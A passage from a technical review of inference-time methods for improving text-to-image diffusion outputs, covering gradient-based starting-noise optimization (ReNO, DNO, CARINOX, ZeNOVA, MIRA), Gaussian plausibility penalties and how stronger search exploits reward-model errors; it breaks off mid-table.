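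With beam search, the 2-billion-parameter Infinity outperformed the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev on compositional benchmarks, and its scores improved more with extra compute than FLUX's did with noise search. The paper attributes this to Infinity's discrete tokens. The coarse tokens stay fixed once chosen, so the search can drop weak layouts early and reuse the computation for a strong layout in all its continuations. Changing a diffusion model's starting noise affects every later step, so the model has to run again from the beginning.

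The two generators also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokens. Methods that branch during denoising can also reuse some computation, but their early estimates are blurry and every part of the picture can still change, which makes it harder to tell which branches to keep.

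## Optimizing the starting noise by gradient

A search algorithm gets one score from the verifier for each image. If the verifier is a neural network, backpropagation can also compute the score's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the starting noise. For Stable Diffusion at 512 pixels, one backward pass computes all 16,384 entries of the gradient. An estimate from the scores of 16 random neighbours of the starting noise would have a cosine similarity of only about √(16/16,384) ≈ 0.03 with the true gradient.

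The chain rule splits the calculation in two, where x is the image and ε the starting noise:

∂r/∂ε = ∂r/∂x · ∂x/∂ε

The first factor comes from the verifier and shows which pixel changes would raise the score. The second comes from the generator and its decoder, and translates those pixel changes into changes in the noise. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore can supply the first factor, but a count of detected objects can't, because it jumps from one whole number to the next.

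### Why many denoising steps make it slow

With a 50-step sampler, ∂x/∂ε is a product of 50 matrices, one per step. A gradient that shrank by 10% at every step would reach the starting noise at 0.5% of its original size, while one that grew by 10% at every step would reach it at 117 times its original size. Ordinary backpropagation also stores the intermediate values of every network pass, so 50 steps need roughly 50 times as much memory as one.

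DOODL (Wallace et al., 2023) addresses the memory problem with an invertible sampler. The sampler carries two coupled copies of the latent and updates each using the other, so it can recover every earlier pair exactly from the later one. DOODL can therefore recompute the latents during the backward pass instead of storing the whole chain. Each update of the noise still requires a full forward and backward pass through the sampler.

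D-Flow, from Ben-Hamu and colleagues in 2024, applies the same idea to flow models. It differentiates through the solver of the flow's differential equation and can optimize the noise for any differentiable loss, including those for inverse problems such as restoring a damaged picture. Eyring and colleagues say it takes about 40 minutes per image.

A third method, from *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2025), optimizes more variables by including the noise that a sampler injects along the way. For a stochastic sampler with 50 injections, this means over 800,000 numbers instead of 16,384. The gradient for noise injected late passes through few network runs, but the gradient for early noise passes through almost all of them. The paper also proposes variants for rewards that have no gradient, and a penalty that keeps the noise statistically plausible.

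### ReNO step by step

ReNO, the method of Eyring and colleagues, avoids the long chain by using a one-step generator. The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a starting noise ε from the Gaussian distribution and set the velocity v to zero.
2. Generate an image from ε in one pass.
3. Compute the total reward R = ImageReward + 5 · HPSv2 + 0.05 · PickScore + CLIPScore.
4. Add a small term that favours noise vectors of typical Gaussian length, and compute the gradient g of the sum with respect to ε.
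5. If g is longer than 0.1, shrink it to that length.
6. Set v to 0.9 · v + η · g and add v to ε. The learning rate η is 5 at 512 pixels and 10 at 1,024 pixels.
7. Save the image if its R is the highest so far.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until 50 updates are complete, then return the saved image.

The weights in step 3 compensate for the scores' different scales. PickScore usually lies between 20 and 30 and HPSv2 between 0.2 and 0.4, while ImageReward mostly lies between −2 and 2. ImageReward still has the most influence after weighting, because its usual range is four times as wide as that of HPSv2 or CLIPScore and eight times as wide as PickScore's.

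Clipping limits how fast the noise changes. At 512 pixels, ε has a typical length of 128, and the first update moves it by at most 0.5. Momentum can increase this to about 5 per update if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. The finished picture therefore tends to share many details with the original. Eyring and colleagues specify Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead along the current velocity, but their pseudocode uses the ordinary form in step 6.

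Gradient ascent doesn't improve the score at every update, so step 7 keeps the best image. The final R is therefore never below its starting value. Keeping the best image also makes ReNO partly a selection method, choosing among about 50 related candidates.

### Results in 2024

The gains on GenEval were large for all five generators. Times and memory are for a single A100 processor.

| Generator | GenEval without ReNO | GenEval with ReNO | Time per image | Memory |
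|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 | 0.59 | 25 s | 25 GB |
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.62 | 20 s | 15 GB |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 | 0.65 | 30 s | 21 GB |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 | 0.65 | 50 s | 39 GB |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 | 0.72 | 30 s | 50 GB |

At the time, 0.72 was higher than the scores of FLUX.1-dev and the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3, which both scored 0.68. For FLUX-schnell, the researchers optimized the noise using one-step images, and the optimized noise also improved the results when the same model ran four steps.

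On SD-Turbo, accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.82 for prompts with two objects and from 0.38 to 0.60 for counting, but only from 0.07 to 0.12 for position. The four smaller generators reached similar overall scores despite their different designs. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models, which are weak at judging how objects relate to each other, limit the scores.

In a user study on about 1,000 prompts, people preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in up to 77% of comparisons. They preferred HyperSDXL with ReNO to Stable Diffusion 3 in 54%. If each prompt contributed one vote, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so this second lead is small at best. People noticed the improvement in looks more than in prompt adherence.

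The comparison with DOODL shows how much time the one-step generator saves. DOODL took 24 seconds per update on the 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1, or 20 minutes per image, and used 40 GB of memory. ReNO took 20 seconds per image on SD-Turbo with all four rewards. With only CLIPScore, which DOODL also optimized, it took 10 seconds and used 10 GB. ReNO raised CLIPScore by 0.12, compared with 0.03 for DOODL. The test covered only 50 prompts in each of three categories. The two methods also used different generators, so part of the gap may come from SD-Turbo rather than the optimization.

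ReNO can also stop early. When limited to about 7 seconds per image, the time SDXL needs for its 50 steps, SD-Turbo with ReNO still scored well above SDXL on attribute binding.

### The choice of rewards

Eyring and colleagues optimized SD-Turbo's starting noise for each reward separately and for all four together. The first three columns are T2I-CompBench scores, and the last is the LAION aesthetic score, which none of the runs optimized.

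| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone achieved 95% of the full gain in colour, but the predicted aesthetic score fell slightly. HPSv2 and PickScore were better for aesthetics and weaker on colour. ImageReward and HPSv2 together did about as well as all four rewards (0.771, 0.623, 0.752 and 5.69). ImageReward's lead in these categories is probably overstated, because ImageReward and the benchmark's scorer are both built on BLIP.

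A leave-one-out test gives better evidence that the pictures improved. The researchers left one reward out of the optimization at a time and checked whether its score rose anyway. On SD-Turbo, CLIPScore improved for 80% of images when it was left out, and each of the other rewards improved for 90 to 95%. HPSv2 and PickScore use the same CLIP architecture, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

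#### Diversity

Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO made images from different seeds more varied, even though it optimized every noise for the same rewards. They generated images from 50 seeds for each of 110 prompts and compared them using DINO, a vision network that turns images into feature vectors. The average similarity fell from 0.770 to 0.712 on SD-Turbo and from 0.835 to 0.763 on SDXL-Turbo. The 50-step versions of the generators produced still more varied images, with average similarities of 0.623 and 0.700. They suggest that ReNO adds structure to each noise and moves it away from the average, but they didn't test this explanation.

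The result may depend on the mild settings and on the Turbo models, whose images already vary little. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) compared several noise optimization methods at three reward strengths, with 64 images per prompt. Stronger optimization for PickScore reduced diversity for every method.

### Newer generators

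In *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO again and added SANA-Sprint, a stronger one-step generator. They also tested best-of-n on two of the three generators.

| Generator | GenEval, one image | Best-of-n | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.68 | – | 0.76 (40 s) |

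ReNO still helped SANA-Sprint, which started at 0.70. Position accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.60, a much larger gain than the rise from 0.07 to 0.11 on SD-Turbo. Optimization apparently works better when the generator already places objects correctly fairly often.

The table also shows that best-of-n, which uses no gradient, achieved about four-fifths of ReNO's improvement in half the time. The test doesn't show which method is better when both have the same amount of time.

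Scores from different papers don't combine well. FLUX-schnell's baseline score is 0.64 in *ReNO* and 0.68 in *Noise Hypernetworks*. ReNO raised the score by 0.08 in both papers, but comparing the baseline from *ReNO* with the result from *Noise Hypernetworks* would give a gain of 0.12.

### Several starts and better rewards

Gradient ascent can get stuck at a noise that scores higher than all nearby noises but still gives a wrong picture. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) shows ReNO runs in which a missing object never appeared and a wrong count never changed. The CARINOX method draws five starting noises, optimizes each for 50 updates and returns the image with the highest total reward. Like ReNO, it uses one-step generators.

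CARINOX also chooses its rewards more systematically. The researchers compared 12 metrics with human ratings in the eight categories of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark. The best metric varied by category:

- For colour, the leader was DA Score, which asks a question-answering model about each object and its attributes. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.77, compared with 0.28 for CLIPScore.
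- For two-dimensional spatial relations, it was VQA Score, which asks whether the image matches the text, at 0.53.
- For shape and texture, it was ImageReward, at 0.52 and 0.73.

Kasaei and colleagues then counted how often each metric ranked in the top three. They chose ImageReward, VQA Score, DA Score and HPS (an earlier version of HPSv2), and used the same four for every prompt, even though the method's full name includes the words "category-aware". A version that weighted the rewards by category changed the mean benchmark score by less than 0.01 on each generator.

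The four rewards produce gradients of very different lengths. At the first update, the average length was 39 for VQA Score and 2.4 for HPS. CARINOX therefore computes the gradients separately and shortens each to a length of at most 0.01 before adding them. In examples without this step, animals looked waxy and fruit had unnatural colours. CARINOX still makes the final choice among the five images by the unweighted sum of the scores. ImageReward has the widest range, so it probably has the most influence on that choice.

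Seven annotators rated images for 200 prompts on how well they matched the text, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Generator | No optimization | ReNO | CARINOX rewards, one start | CARINOX, five starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Both changes helped, but the extra starts need five times as many updates. On the automatic benchmark, going from one start to five raised SD-Turbo's mean score only from 0.554 to 0.573. The human ratings are better evidence than the benchmark scores, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose the rewards, and DA Score works much like the benchmark's scorer for colour, shape and texture. The benchmark's baselines again differ between papers, with SD-Turbo scoring 0.49 for texture in the main CARINOX results and 0.57 in *ReNO*.

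The headline gains also differ between versions of the paper. The 2025 text reports an average gain of about 19 percentage points on both T2I-CompBench++ and HRS, a benchmark that includes style and written text. The journal abstract (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 16% and 11%.

CARINOX took 60 to 70 seconds per image and 33 to 43 GB of memory on an H100 processor. The times listed for ReNO are identical to the older A100 figures, so the difference in speed on the same processor is probably larger than the table shows. Image quality measured by FID got worse, from 8.1 for plain SD-Turbo to 10.1 with ReNO and 12.9 with CARINOX. CARINOX therefore raised FID by more than half, though Kasaei and colleagues call the loss minimal.

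### Gradients compared with gradient-free search

Chang and Ye compared gradient and gradient-free methods with the same number of reward evaluations. Their own gradient-free method, ZeNOVA, repeats these steps:

1. Score four fresh Gaussian draws in turn, and switch to any that beats the current noise.
2. Make 12 neighbours by shrinking the current noise and adding random noise, then score their images.
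3. Average the random directions, giving much more weight to those with higher scores.
4. Turn the noise towards this average, adding some randomness, and adjust its length separately so that it stays close to that of a Gaussian draw.

The neighbours' correlation with the current noise rises from 0.44 at first to 0.995 at the end, so they start far away and finish very close. In most tests, the weight in step 3 is proportional to exp(1,000 · r), so a neighbour whose r is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. The average is then nearly the same as the best neighbour's direction.

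Each method received 400 reward evaluations per image when optimizing ImageReward and 800 when optimizing PickScore. The other reward served as the held-out metric. DMD2 is another distilled generator.

| Generator | Score | One image | Best-of-n | ReNO | ZeNOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | ImageReward (target) | 1.05 | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| SDXL-Turbo | PickScore (held out) | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.96 | 23.36 |
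| SDXL-Turbo | PickScore (target) | 21.54 | 23.19 | 25.10 | 23.46 |
| SDXL-Turbo | ImageReward (held out) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| DMD2 | ImageReward (target) | 0.57 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 1.77 |
| DMD2 | PickScore (held out) | 21.43 | 22.17 | 20.99 | 22.40 |
| DMD2 | PickScore (target) | 20.45 | 22.05 | 23.40 | 22.64 |
| DMD2 | ImageReward (held out) | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Following the gradient was clearly the better way to raise PickScore itself. But on the held-out reward, best-of-n beat ReNO in all four tests, and ZeNOVA beat both. In one case, ReNO scored lower on the held-out reward than a single unoptimized image. ORIGEN, which adds random noise to each gradient step, reached the highest ImageReward on SDXL-Turbo (1.82), but its held-out PickScore dropped to 21.18.

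The test disadvantages ReNO by running it for 400 or 800 updates instead of the usual 50 and by optimizing a single reward, although ReNO's design relies on several rewards and an early stop to limit over-optimization. However, the compute budget favors ReNO because it doesn't count backward passes. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so ReNO used roughly twice the compute. It also needed a 40 GB processor, while the gradient-free methods ran on 24 GB.

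Fresh draws account for much of ZeNOVA's lead over best-of-n. Without them, its PickScore on SDXL-Turbo was 23.19, the same as for best-of-n, and its ImageReward was 1.73, compared with 1.69 for best-of-n. This fits the earlier finding that purely local search has trouble beating independent draws.

No published comparison tests ReNO with its normal four rewards and 50 updates against best-of-n with the same rewards and running time. ReNO can't use verifiers that have no gradient. When a text-recognition program scored how accurately SDXL-Turbo wrote the requested words, ZeNOVA raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.51, and best-of-n raised it to 0.48.

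## Keeping optimized noise close to the Gaussian distribution

An optimizer can move the starting noise to arrays that look nothing like the Gaussian noise used in training, where the network may make large errors. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, which introduces the DNO method, gives an example in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 received the prompt "black duck" and the reward was the average brightness of the pixels. After 50 updates without any safeguard, the image showed a white duck instead of a black one.

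Some methods add a penalty for implausible noise to the reward. Others restrict where the noise can move, or how far.

### Why plain likelihood fails

An obvious penalty would use the probability density of the noise. For an array ε of d independent standard Gaussian entries, the logarithm of the density is

log p(ε) = −‖ε‖²/2 + constant

where ‖ε‖ is the length, or norm, of the array. The density is highest when every entry is zero, so maximizing it shrinks the noise towards an array that a random draw never produces.

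Gaussian samples rarely land near the density's peak at the origin because there is so little space around it. In d dimensions, the surface area of a sphere of radius r grows as r^(d−1). For Stable Diffusion at 512 pixels, d = 16,384. The density at a point of length 64 is e^6,144 times as high as at a point of length 128, but the sphere of radius 64 has a surface area about e^11,356 times smaller. A sample is therefore about e^5,212 times less likely to have a length near 64 than near 128.

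Multiplying the density by the surface area gives the distribution of the length itself, the chi distribution. Its logarithm, without the constant, is the norm term that several methods use as their penalty:

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Writing r for the length, the derivative is (d − 1)/r − r, which is zero at r = √(d − 1). For d = 16,384 the peak is at 127.996. The second derivative there is −2, so close to the peak

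K ≈ K_max − (r − 127.996)²

This is the logarithm of a normal curve with variance ½ (a standard deviation of about 0.71). At a length of 130, the logarithm is about 4 below its peak, so that length is about 1/54 as likely as the peak length. At a length of 136, it is 63 below the peak.

The ordinary density does work in a method that also adds random noise at every step. Langevin dynamics, which Chang and Ye describe as the basis of several gradient methods, follows

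dε = (−ε + ∇r/λ) dt + √2 dw

Here ∇r is the reward gradient with respect to the noise, λ weights the reward, and dw is fresh random input. The term −ε comes from the plain log-density and shrinks the noise vector, while the random input lengthens it. Without a reward, these two effects balance when the noise is typical of an ordinary Gaussian draw.

#### The norm term in ReNO

ReNO, the gradient method for one-step generators, has no such random input and uses K, which Eyring and colleagues multiply by 0.01 before adding it to the reward. With that weight, a length of 130 lowers the total by only 0.04 and a length of 136 lowers it by 0.63. For comparison, ImageReward rose by 0.69 on SD-Turbo even when they did not optimize for it. The term therefore prevents large changes in length, but a big enough reward gain can still lead to lengths that ordinary draws never have. Eyring and colleagues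 report no test of ReNO without this term.

#### Norm-guided interpolation

The clearest evidence that length matters comes from *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, which varied the length of a noise vector while keeping its direction fixed. FID was worse at lengths above and below 128, and an ImageNet classifier recognized the intended object less accurately.

This is a problem when blending noises, because the midpoint of two independent draws has a norm of about 128/√2 ≈ 90.5, which lowers K by about 1,580. The researchers therefore look for a path between two noises along which the norm stays likely. They divide the path into short segments, multiply each segment's length by the negative log-probability of the norm at its midpoint, and minimize the sum. To average several noises, they find the point that minimizes the total of these sums over its paths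 to all the noises.

They used these averages to generate rare objects such as a payphone or an oxygen mask. They inverted a few example pictures to noises, found their centre and passed it to SeedSelect, an earlier method that optimizes a noise until the right object appears. SeedSelect could take five minutes from a random start, but from the centre it ran for at most five updates, or about 20 seconds on an A100.

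The paper also reports better images than with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc. The norm can't fully explain that result, because every point on an arc between two noises of length 128 also has length 128.

### Patterns that the length misses

An array of ones has almost exactly the length expected of Gaussian noise, so it passes the norm test. But the average of 16,384 Gaussian entries has a standard deviation of only 1/128, so the array's average of 1 is 128 standard deviations too high. The gradient of K can't correct this, because it points along ε and changes only the length.

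The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so the all-ones direction is exactly as likely as any other. An array in that direction is implausible because it fails a simple check that practically all draws pass. Anyone designing a penalty has to choose which checks to use, and an array can pass one and fail another.

Moment penalties measure how far the averages of the entries' powers are from their values for a Gaussian. The mean should be close to 0, the mean square close to 1 and the mean fourth power close to 3. Spectrum penalties compare the power at each spatial frequency with the flat spectrum of independent noise. The table shows the results of these checks on artificial arrays of 16,384 numbers, arranged in four channels as in Stable Diffusion.

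| Array | Length | Mean | Mean fourth power | Power spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draw | about 128 | about 0 | about 3 | flat on average |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | no power |
| All ones | 128 | 1 | 1 | all at frequency zero |
| One entry of 64 or −64 per channel (two of each sign), zeros elsewhere | 128 | 0 | 4,096 | flat |
| Gaussian draw with each channel sorted from smallest to largest | about 128 | about 0 | about 3 | mostly low frequencies |

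The sorted draw passes every moment test because sorting doesn't change the values, but it is a smooth ramp from top to bottom, which only the spectrum test detects. The array with four spikes has a perfectly flat spectrum, so detecting that it isn't Gaussian noise requires the fourth-power test.

A spectrum penalty is least sensitive at the lowest frequencies, which carry most of the layout. These frequencies have few independent components, and measured power varies more from draw to draw when a band has fewer components. It varies by about 20% in a band with 50 components, compared with about 2% in a band with 5,000. An optimizer can therefore change the lowest frequencies a lot before the change looks unusual.

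#### DNO's probability bounds

DNO uses moments, but turns them into probabilities. It optimizes the starting noise together with the noise that a stochastic sampler adds later, and computes its penalty as follows:

1. Divide the noise into m blocks z₁, …, z_m of k numbers each. The default is k = 2.
2. Compute M₁, the length of the average block.
3. Compute M₂, the distance between the blocks' covariance matrix, (1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, and the identity matrix.
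4. Convert both into upper bounds on the probability that a Gaussian draw would deviate as much.
5. Repeat with the numbers in random orders, average the logarithms of the bounds and add the result to the reward with a weight γ.

The bounds are

p₁ = min{2 · exp(−m · M₁²/(2k)), 1}

p₂ = min{2 · exp(−m · [max(√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)]²/2), 1}

The paper prints "max" in place of the outer "min", which must be a slip because a probability can't exceed 1.

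For the starting noise alone, m = 8,192. The all-ones array has M₁ = √2, so p₁ = 2e^−4,096 and the penalty is very large. The zero array has the correct mean but the wrong covariance, with M₂ = 1 and p₂ of about 2e^−651. Small deviations are not penalized, because both bounds stay at 1 until the deviation is larger than usual. For M₁, this threshold is about 0.018, and roughly three-quarters of Gaussian draws fall below it.

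The drawback of random reordering is that the penalty, averaged over all possible orders, doesn't depend on where each number was originally. A sorted Gaussian draw therefore gets the same penalty as the unsorted one. DNO's penalty can detect noise that is too bright overall or too uniform, but not an unusual spatial pattern made from ordinary values.

#### Results with and without the penalty

The researchers used 1,000 seeds to test the penalty with rewards that conflict with the prompt, such as brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. The penalty slowed the optimization slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to CLIPScore and a second image–text model. Among images of almost the same brightness, those made without the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour.

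With ordinary reward models, the noise left the Gaussian distribution much more slowly, and the penalty made less difference. When the researchers optimized the aesthetic score, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and had no significant effect on speed. The need for a penalty therefore depends on how strongly the reward conflicts with the prompt.

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) reuses the penalty in a method that changes both the prompt and the noise to make images safer. It applies the penalty to the noise of all 50 denoising steps and warns that image quality suffers greatly when this noise is far from Gaussian.

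#### Changing only part of the noise

SES, the evolutionary search over low frequencies, uses no penalty but leaves the noise's high frequencies as drawn. Ye and colleagues argue that this keeps the search from raising scores through high-frequency changes that viewers can't see, as gradient methods such as DNO do.

This can't prevent every failure. Overall brightness is a low-frequency property, so a search of this kind could still turn a black duck white.

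### Keeping the noise on a sphere

The simplest alternative to a norm penalty is to rescale the noise to length √d after every update. The length is then always right, and there is no penalty weight to tune. A closely related method turns the noise along the surface of the sphere. If u is the current direction and v is a step perpendicular to it, measured as an angle, the new direction is

u′ = cos(‖v‖) · u + sin(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖

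This formula, called the exponential map, keeps the length exactly constant. For small steps, it gives almost the same result as rescaling.

Neither approach excludes strange patterns any better than K does, since the all-ones array lies on the sphere. A comparison by Chang and Ye suggests that an exact constraint on length adds little. They tested ReNO against MoNO, a gradient method that uses the exponential map, and scored the images with a reward model that neither method had optimized. Averaged over prompts, MoNO was slightly better in two of four tests, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in the fourth. When both methods optimized ImageReward on the distilled generator DMD2, PickScore fell from 21.43 for unoptimized images to 21.07 with MoNO and 20.99 with ReNO. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

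#### The manifold constraint in ZeNOVA

ZeNOVA, which Chang and Ye proposed in October 2026, also turns the noise with the exponential map but lets its length vary. At each step, the length ρ changes to

ρ′ = ρ + η · [(d − 1)/ρ − ρ + (u · g)/λ] + √(2η) · ξ

Here g is the estimated reward gradient, η is a step size and ξ is a random number. The first two terms in the brackets are the derivative of K, so they pull the length towards 127.996. The random term keeps the length from settling exactly there. Without a reward, the length would follow the chi distribution.

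Separating length from direction matters more for ZeNOVA than for ReNO because ZeNOVA estimates its gradient from a few scored neighbours. Most of this estimate is random error, and random steps make the noise longer. When Chang and Ye replaced the true PickScore gradient with an estimate in ordinary Langevin dynamics, the length drifted away from 128 and the images collapsed.

Their ablation on SDXL-Turbo shows how much the constraint helps. The last row has the same scores as their plain Langevin baseline, so each row apparently removes one more component.

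| Version | ImageReward | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ZeNOVA | 1.81 | 23.46 | 0.51 |
| Without fresh draws | 1.73 | 23.19 | 0.44 |
| Also without averaging rewards over a shrinking neighbourhood | 1.70 | 23.30 | 0.38 |
| Also without the spherical update | 1.40 | 22.27 | 0.38 |

Removing the spherical update caused the largest drop in both reward models' scores and left the method well behind best-of-n, but made no real difference to text accuracy.

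Chang and Ye also compared the constraints on a toy problem with two-dimensional noise. Gradient ascent with a fixed length, a norm penalty or the exponential map reached only some of the high-reward areas, while their update covered them all. The toy problem probably exaggerates the harm of fixing the length, because the length of a Gaussian draw varies by about half its average in two dimensions but by about 0.6% in 16,384.

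### Small steps and early stopping

ReNO's gradient clipping and its limit of 50 updates also restrict how far the noise can move. Eyring and colleagues say they don't want the noise with the highest reward, because it would probably be an adversarial example, an input that exploits the reward models' errors.

These limits are looser than they seem. With the settings for 512-pixel images, if every gradient pointed in the same direction, momentum would let the noise move about 21 units in 10 updates and about 205 in 50, which is more than the distance between two independent draws (about 181). Real gradients change direction, and ReNO's final images usually resemble the originals, so actual movements must be much smaller. But the resemblance depends on the optimizer's path, since the limits don't guarantee it.

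Eyring and colleagues do not report any runs without clipping. The evidence on early stopping is indirect. Held-out rewards rose for most images in ReNO's usual short runs with several rewards, but the held-out reward fell in one of Chang and Ye's much longer runs with a single reward. These runs differed in both the number of updates and the number of rewards, so either could explain the different results.

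### Valid noise and verifier errors

Eyring and colleagues make the stronger claim that ReNO's images should not show reward hacking if the one-step generator is well calibrated, its weights are frozen and the noise stays near the Gaussian distribution. They reason that a frozen generator given ordinary noise makes ordinary images, and that reward models are fairly reliable on those.

They illustrate this with a deliberately crude reward that favours one colour channel and penalizes the other two. In a short run on one prompt, the optimizer first recoloured a car and then began to change the background, but the picture didn't become a plain red or blue rectangle.

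Optimized noise can pass every general test of plausibility and still be extremely rare in the one respect the verifier rewards. Suppose the score is a linear function of the noise, as in the earlier model of local search. Rotating the noise until its component in the rewarded direction is 10 raises the score to 10 standard deviations above the mean, which a random seed would reach about once in 10²³ draws. Yet that component contributes only 100 of the 16,384 units of squared length. If the rewarded direction is spread over many positions and frequencies, the length, moments and spectrum can all look typical.

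Whether such an image is good depends on the verifier. Even best-of-n, which uses only Gaussian draws, favours images that the verifier overrates, and optimization can exploit the verifier's errors much further. The DNO paper treats this as one of two kinds of reward hacking, in which images score highly through a shortcut in the reward but remain barely distinguishable from the generator's usual output. In the other kind, which is the only one DNO's penalty addresses, images leave the generator's distribution.

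Eyring and colleagues may have seen a case of the first kind. When they optimized the LAION aesthetic score, it went up, but the pictures didn't always look better. They suspect this predictor is easier to exploit because it ignores the prompt.

#### Constraining the images instead

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that limiting the noise is not enough and that a method should constrain the images directly. They state as a proposition that similar noises don't guarantee similar images, and show that tiny changes in the noise can produce very different images. This doesn't refute the claim about ReNO, which concerns how close a noise is to the Gaussian distribution, not how close two noises are to each other. Two noises drawn independently from that distribution are far apart and give different images, but both images can be good.

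Their tests of DNO are more relevant. With the aesthetic score as the reward and a prompt for a fly, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it, despite its noise penalty. They also compared optimized images for 45 animal prompts with 900 ordinary images using CMMD, a distance between image collections. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. Any method that improves the images should produce some distance, so the figure for DNO doesn't measure exploitation alone.

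MIRA runs the sampler from both the original noise and the optimized noise. For each run, it takes a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the network's score estimates over all the denoising steps. The difference between the two sums approximates how far the image distribution has moved, and MIRA subtracts β times this difference from the reward. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In two separate user studies with 50 prompts, people preferred MIRA to DNO in 56% of comparisons on SDXL, and to ReNO in 63% on SDXL-Turbo.

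The constraint still needs tuning. When Zhai and colleagues raised β, the reward fell and CLIPScore improved. A low β allowed reward exploitation, while a high β left little room to improve the image.

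## How stronger search exploits verifier errors

An image can get the highest score in a search because it is good or because the verifier overrates it. Every search therefore favours overrated images to some extent, and a larger search favours them more. Verifier exploitation is the part of the gain in score that comes from this overrating.

### When quality stops following the score

In the normal model of best-of-n, if score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 images raises the score by 2.34 standard deviations and quality by 1.17. With 1,000 images, the gains are 3.24 and 1.62. The gap widens as the number of images grows, but average quality never falls, because in this model a higher score is always evidence of a better image.

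Quality can fall if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose the score is the true quality, which is normally distributed, plus an independent error. An extreme score then comes from an exceptional image, an exceptional error or some of both. The tail of the error distribution decides which is more likely:

- With normal errors, the expected quality of the selected image keeps rising with n.
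- If the probability of a large error falls exponentially with its size, quality levels off. With a Laplace distribution and the same correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.82 standard deviations above the mean for any number of seeds.
- If the tail is heavier still, as in a power law, the selected image's expected quality eventually returns to that of a random image, while its score keeps rising.

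A rare flaw in the verifier has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of images are only average in quality but contain something that always makes them score higher than the rest. For the other 99%, score and quality follow the normal model. The two quality columns give the selected image's expected quality in standard deviations above the mean.

| n | Quality without the flaw | Chance that at least one image triggers the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
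|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 4% | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 64 | 1.17 | 47% | 0.62 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 92% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at about 22 images and then declines. A flaw that affects one image in 100 would be easy to miss in a small test of the verifier, but it determines the outcome of most large searches.

A verifier may also measure only some aspects of quality. If more attractive images tend to follow the prompt slightly less closely, selecting for looks reduces prompt adherence, even when the verifier judges looks perfectly and there is no heavy tail.

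### Exploitation with ordinary images

Best-of-n returns only images that the generator could already have made, and it makes none of them more than n times as likely. If one image in 10,000 has a particular fault, the image chosen from 64 samples has that fault at most 0.64% of the time. When best-of-n exploits verifier errors, it therefore mostly shifts the output towards certain ordinary images.

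#### Loss of variety

In the ImageNet tests of Ma and colleagues, selection with DINO or CLIP classifiers kept raising the Inception Score, but FID began to worsen after a certain amount of search. To find out why, they measured precision (how many generated images resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover). Precision rose and recall fell, so individual images improved while the collection became less varied. The classifiers score each image separately, so selecting by their scores doesn't reward variety.

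A verifier that scores the whole collection avoids this. Ma and colleagues used FID itself as the verifier, starting with 1,024 random images and repeatedly adding whichever candidate batch brought the collection's statistics closest to those of ImageNet, and FID kept improving. This approach needs a reference collection and thousands of outputs, so it can't help a user who wants one picture, though the loss of variety may not matter to that user.

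#### Looks against prompt adherence

On DrawBench, Ma and colleagues selected the best of 96 FLUX.1-dev images with each verifier and scored the results with all of them:

| Verifier used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
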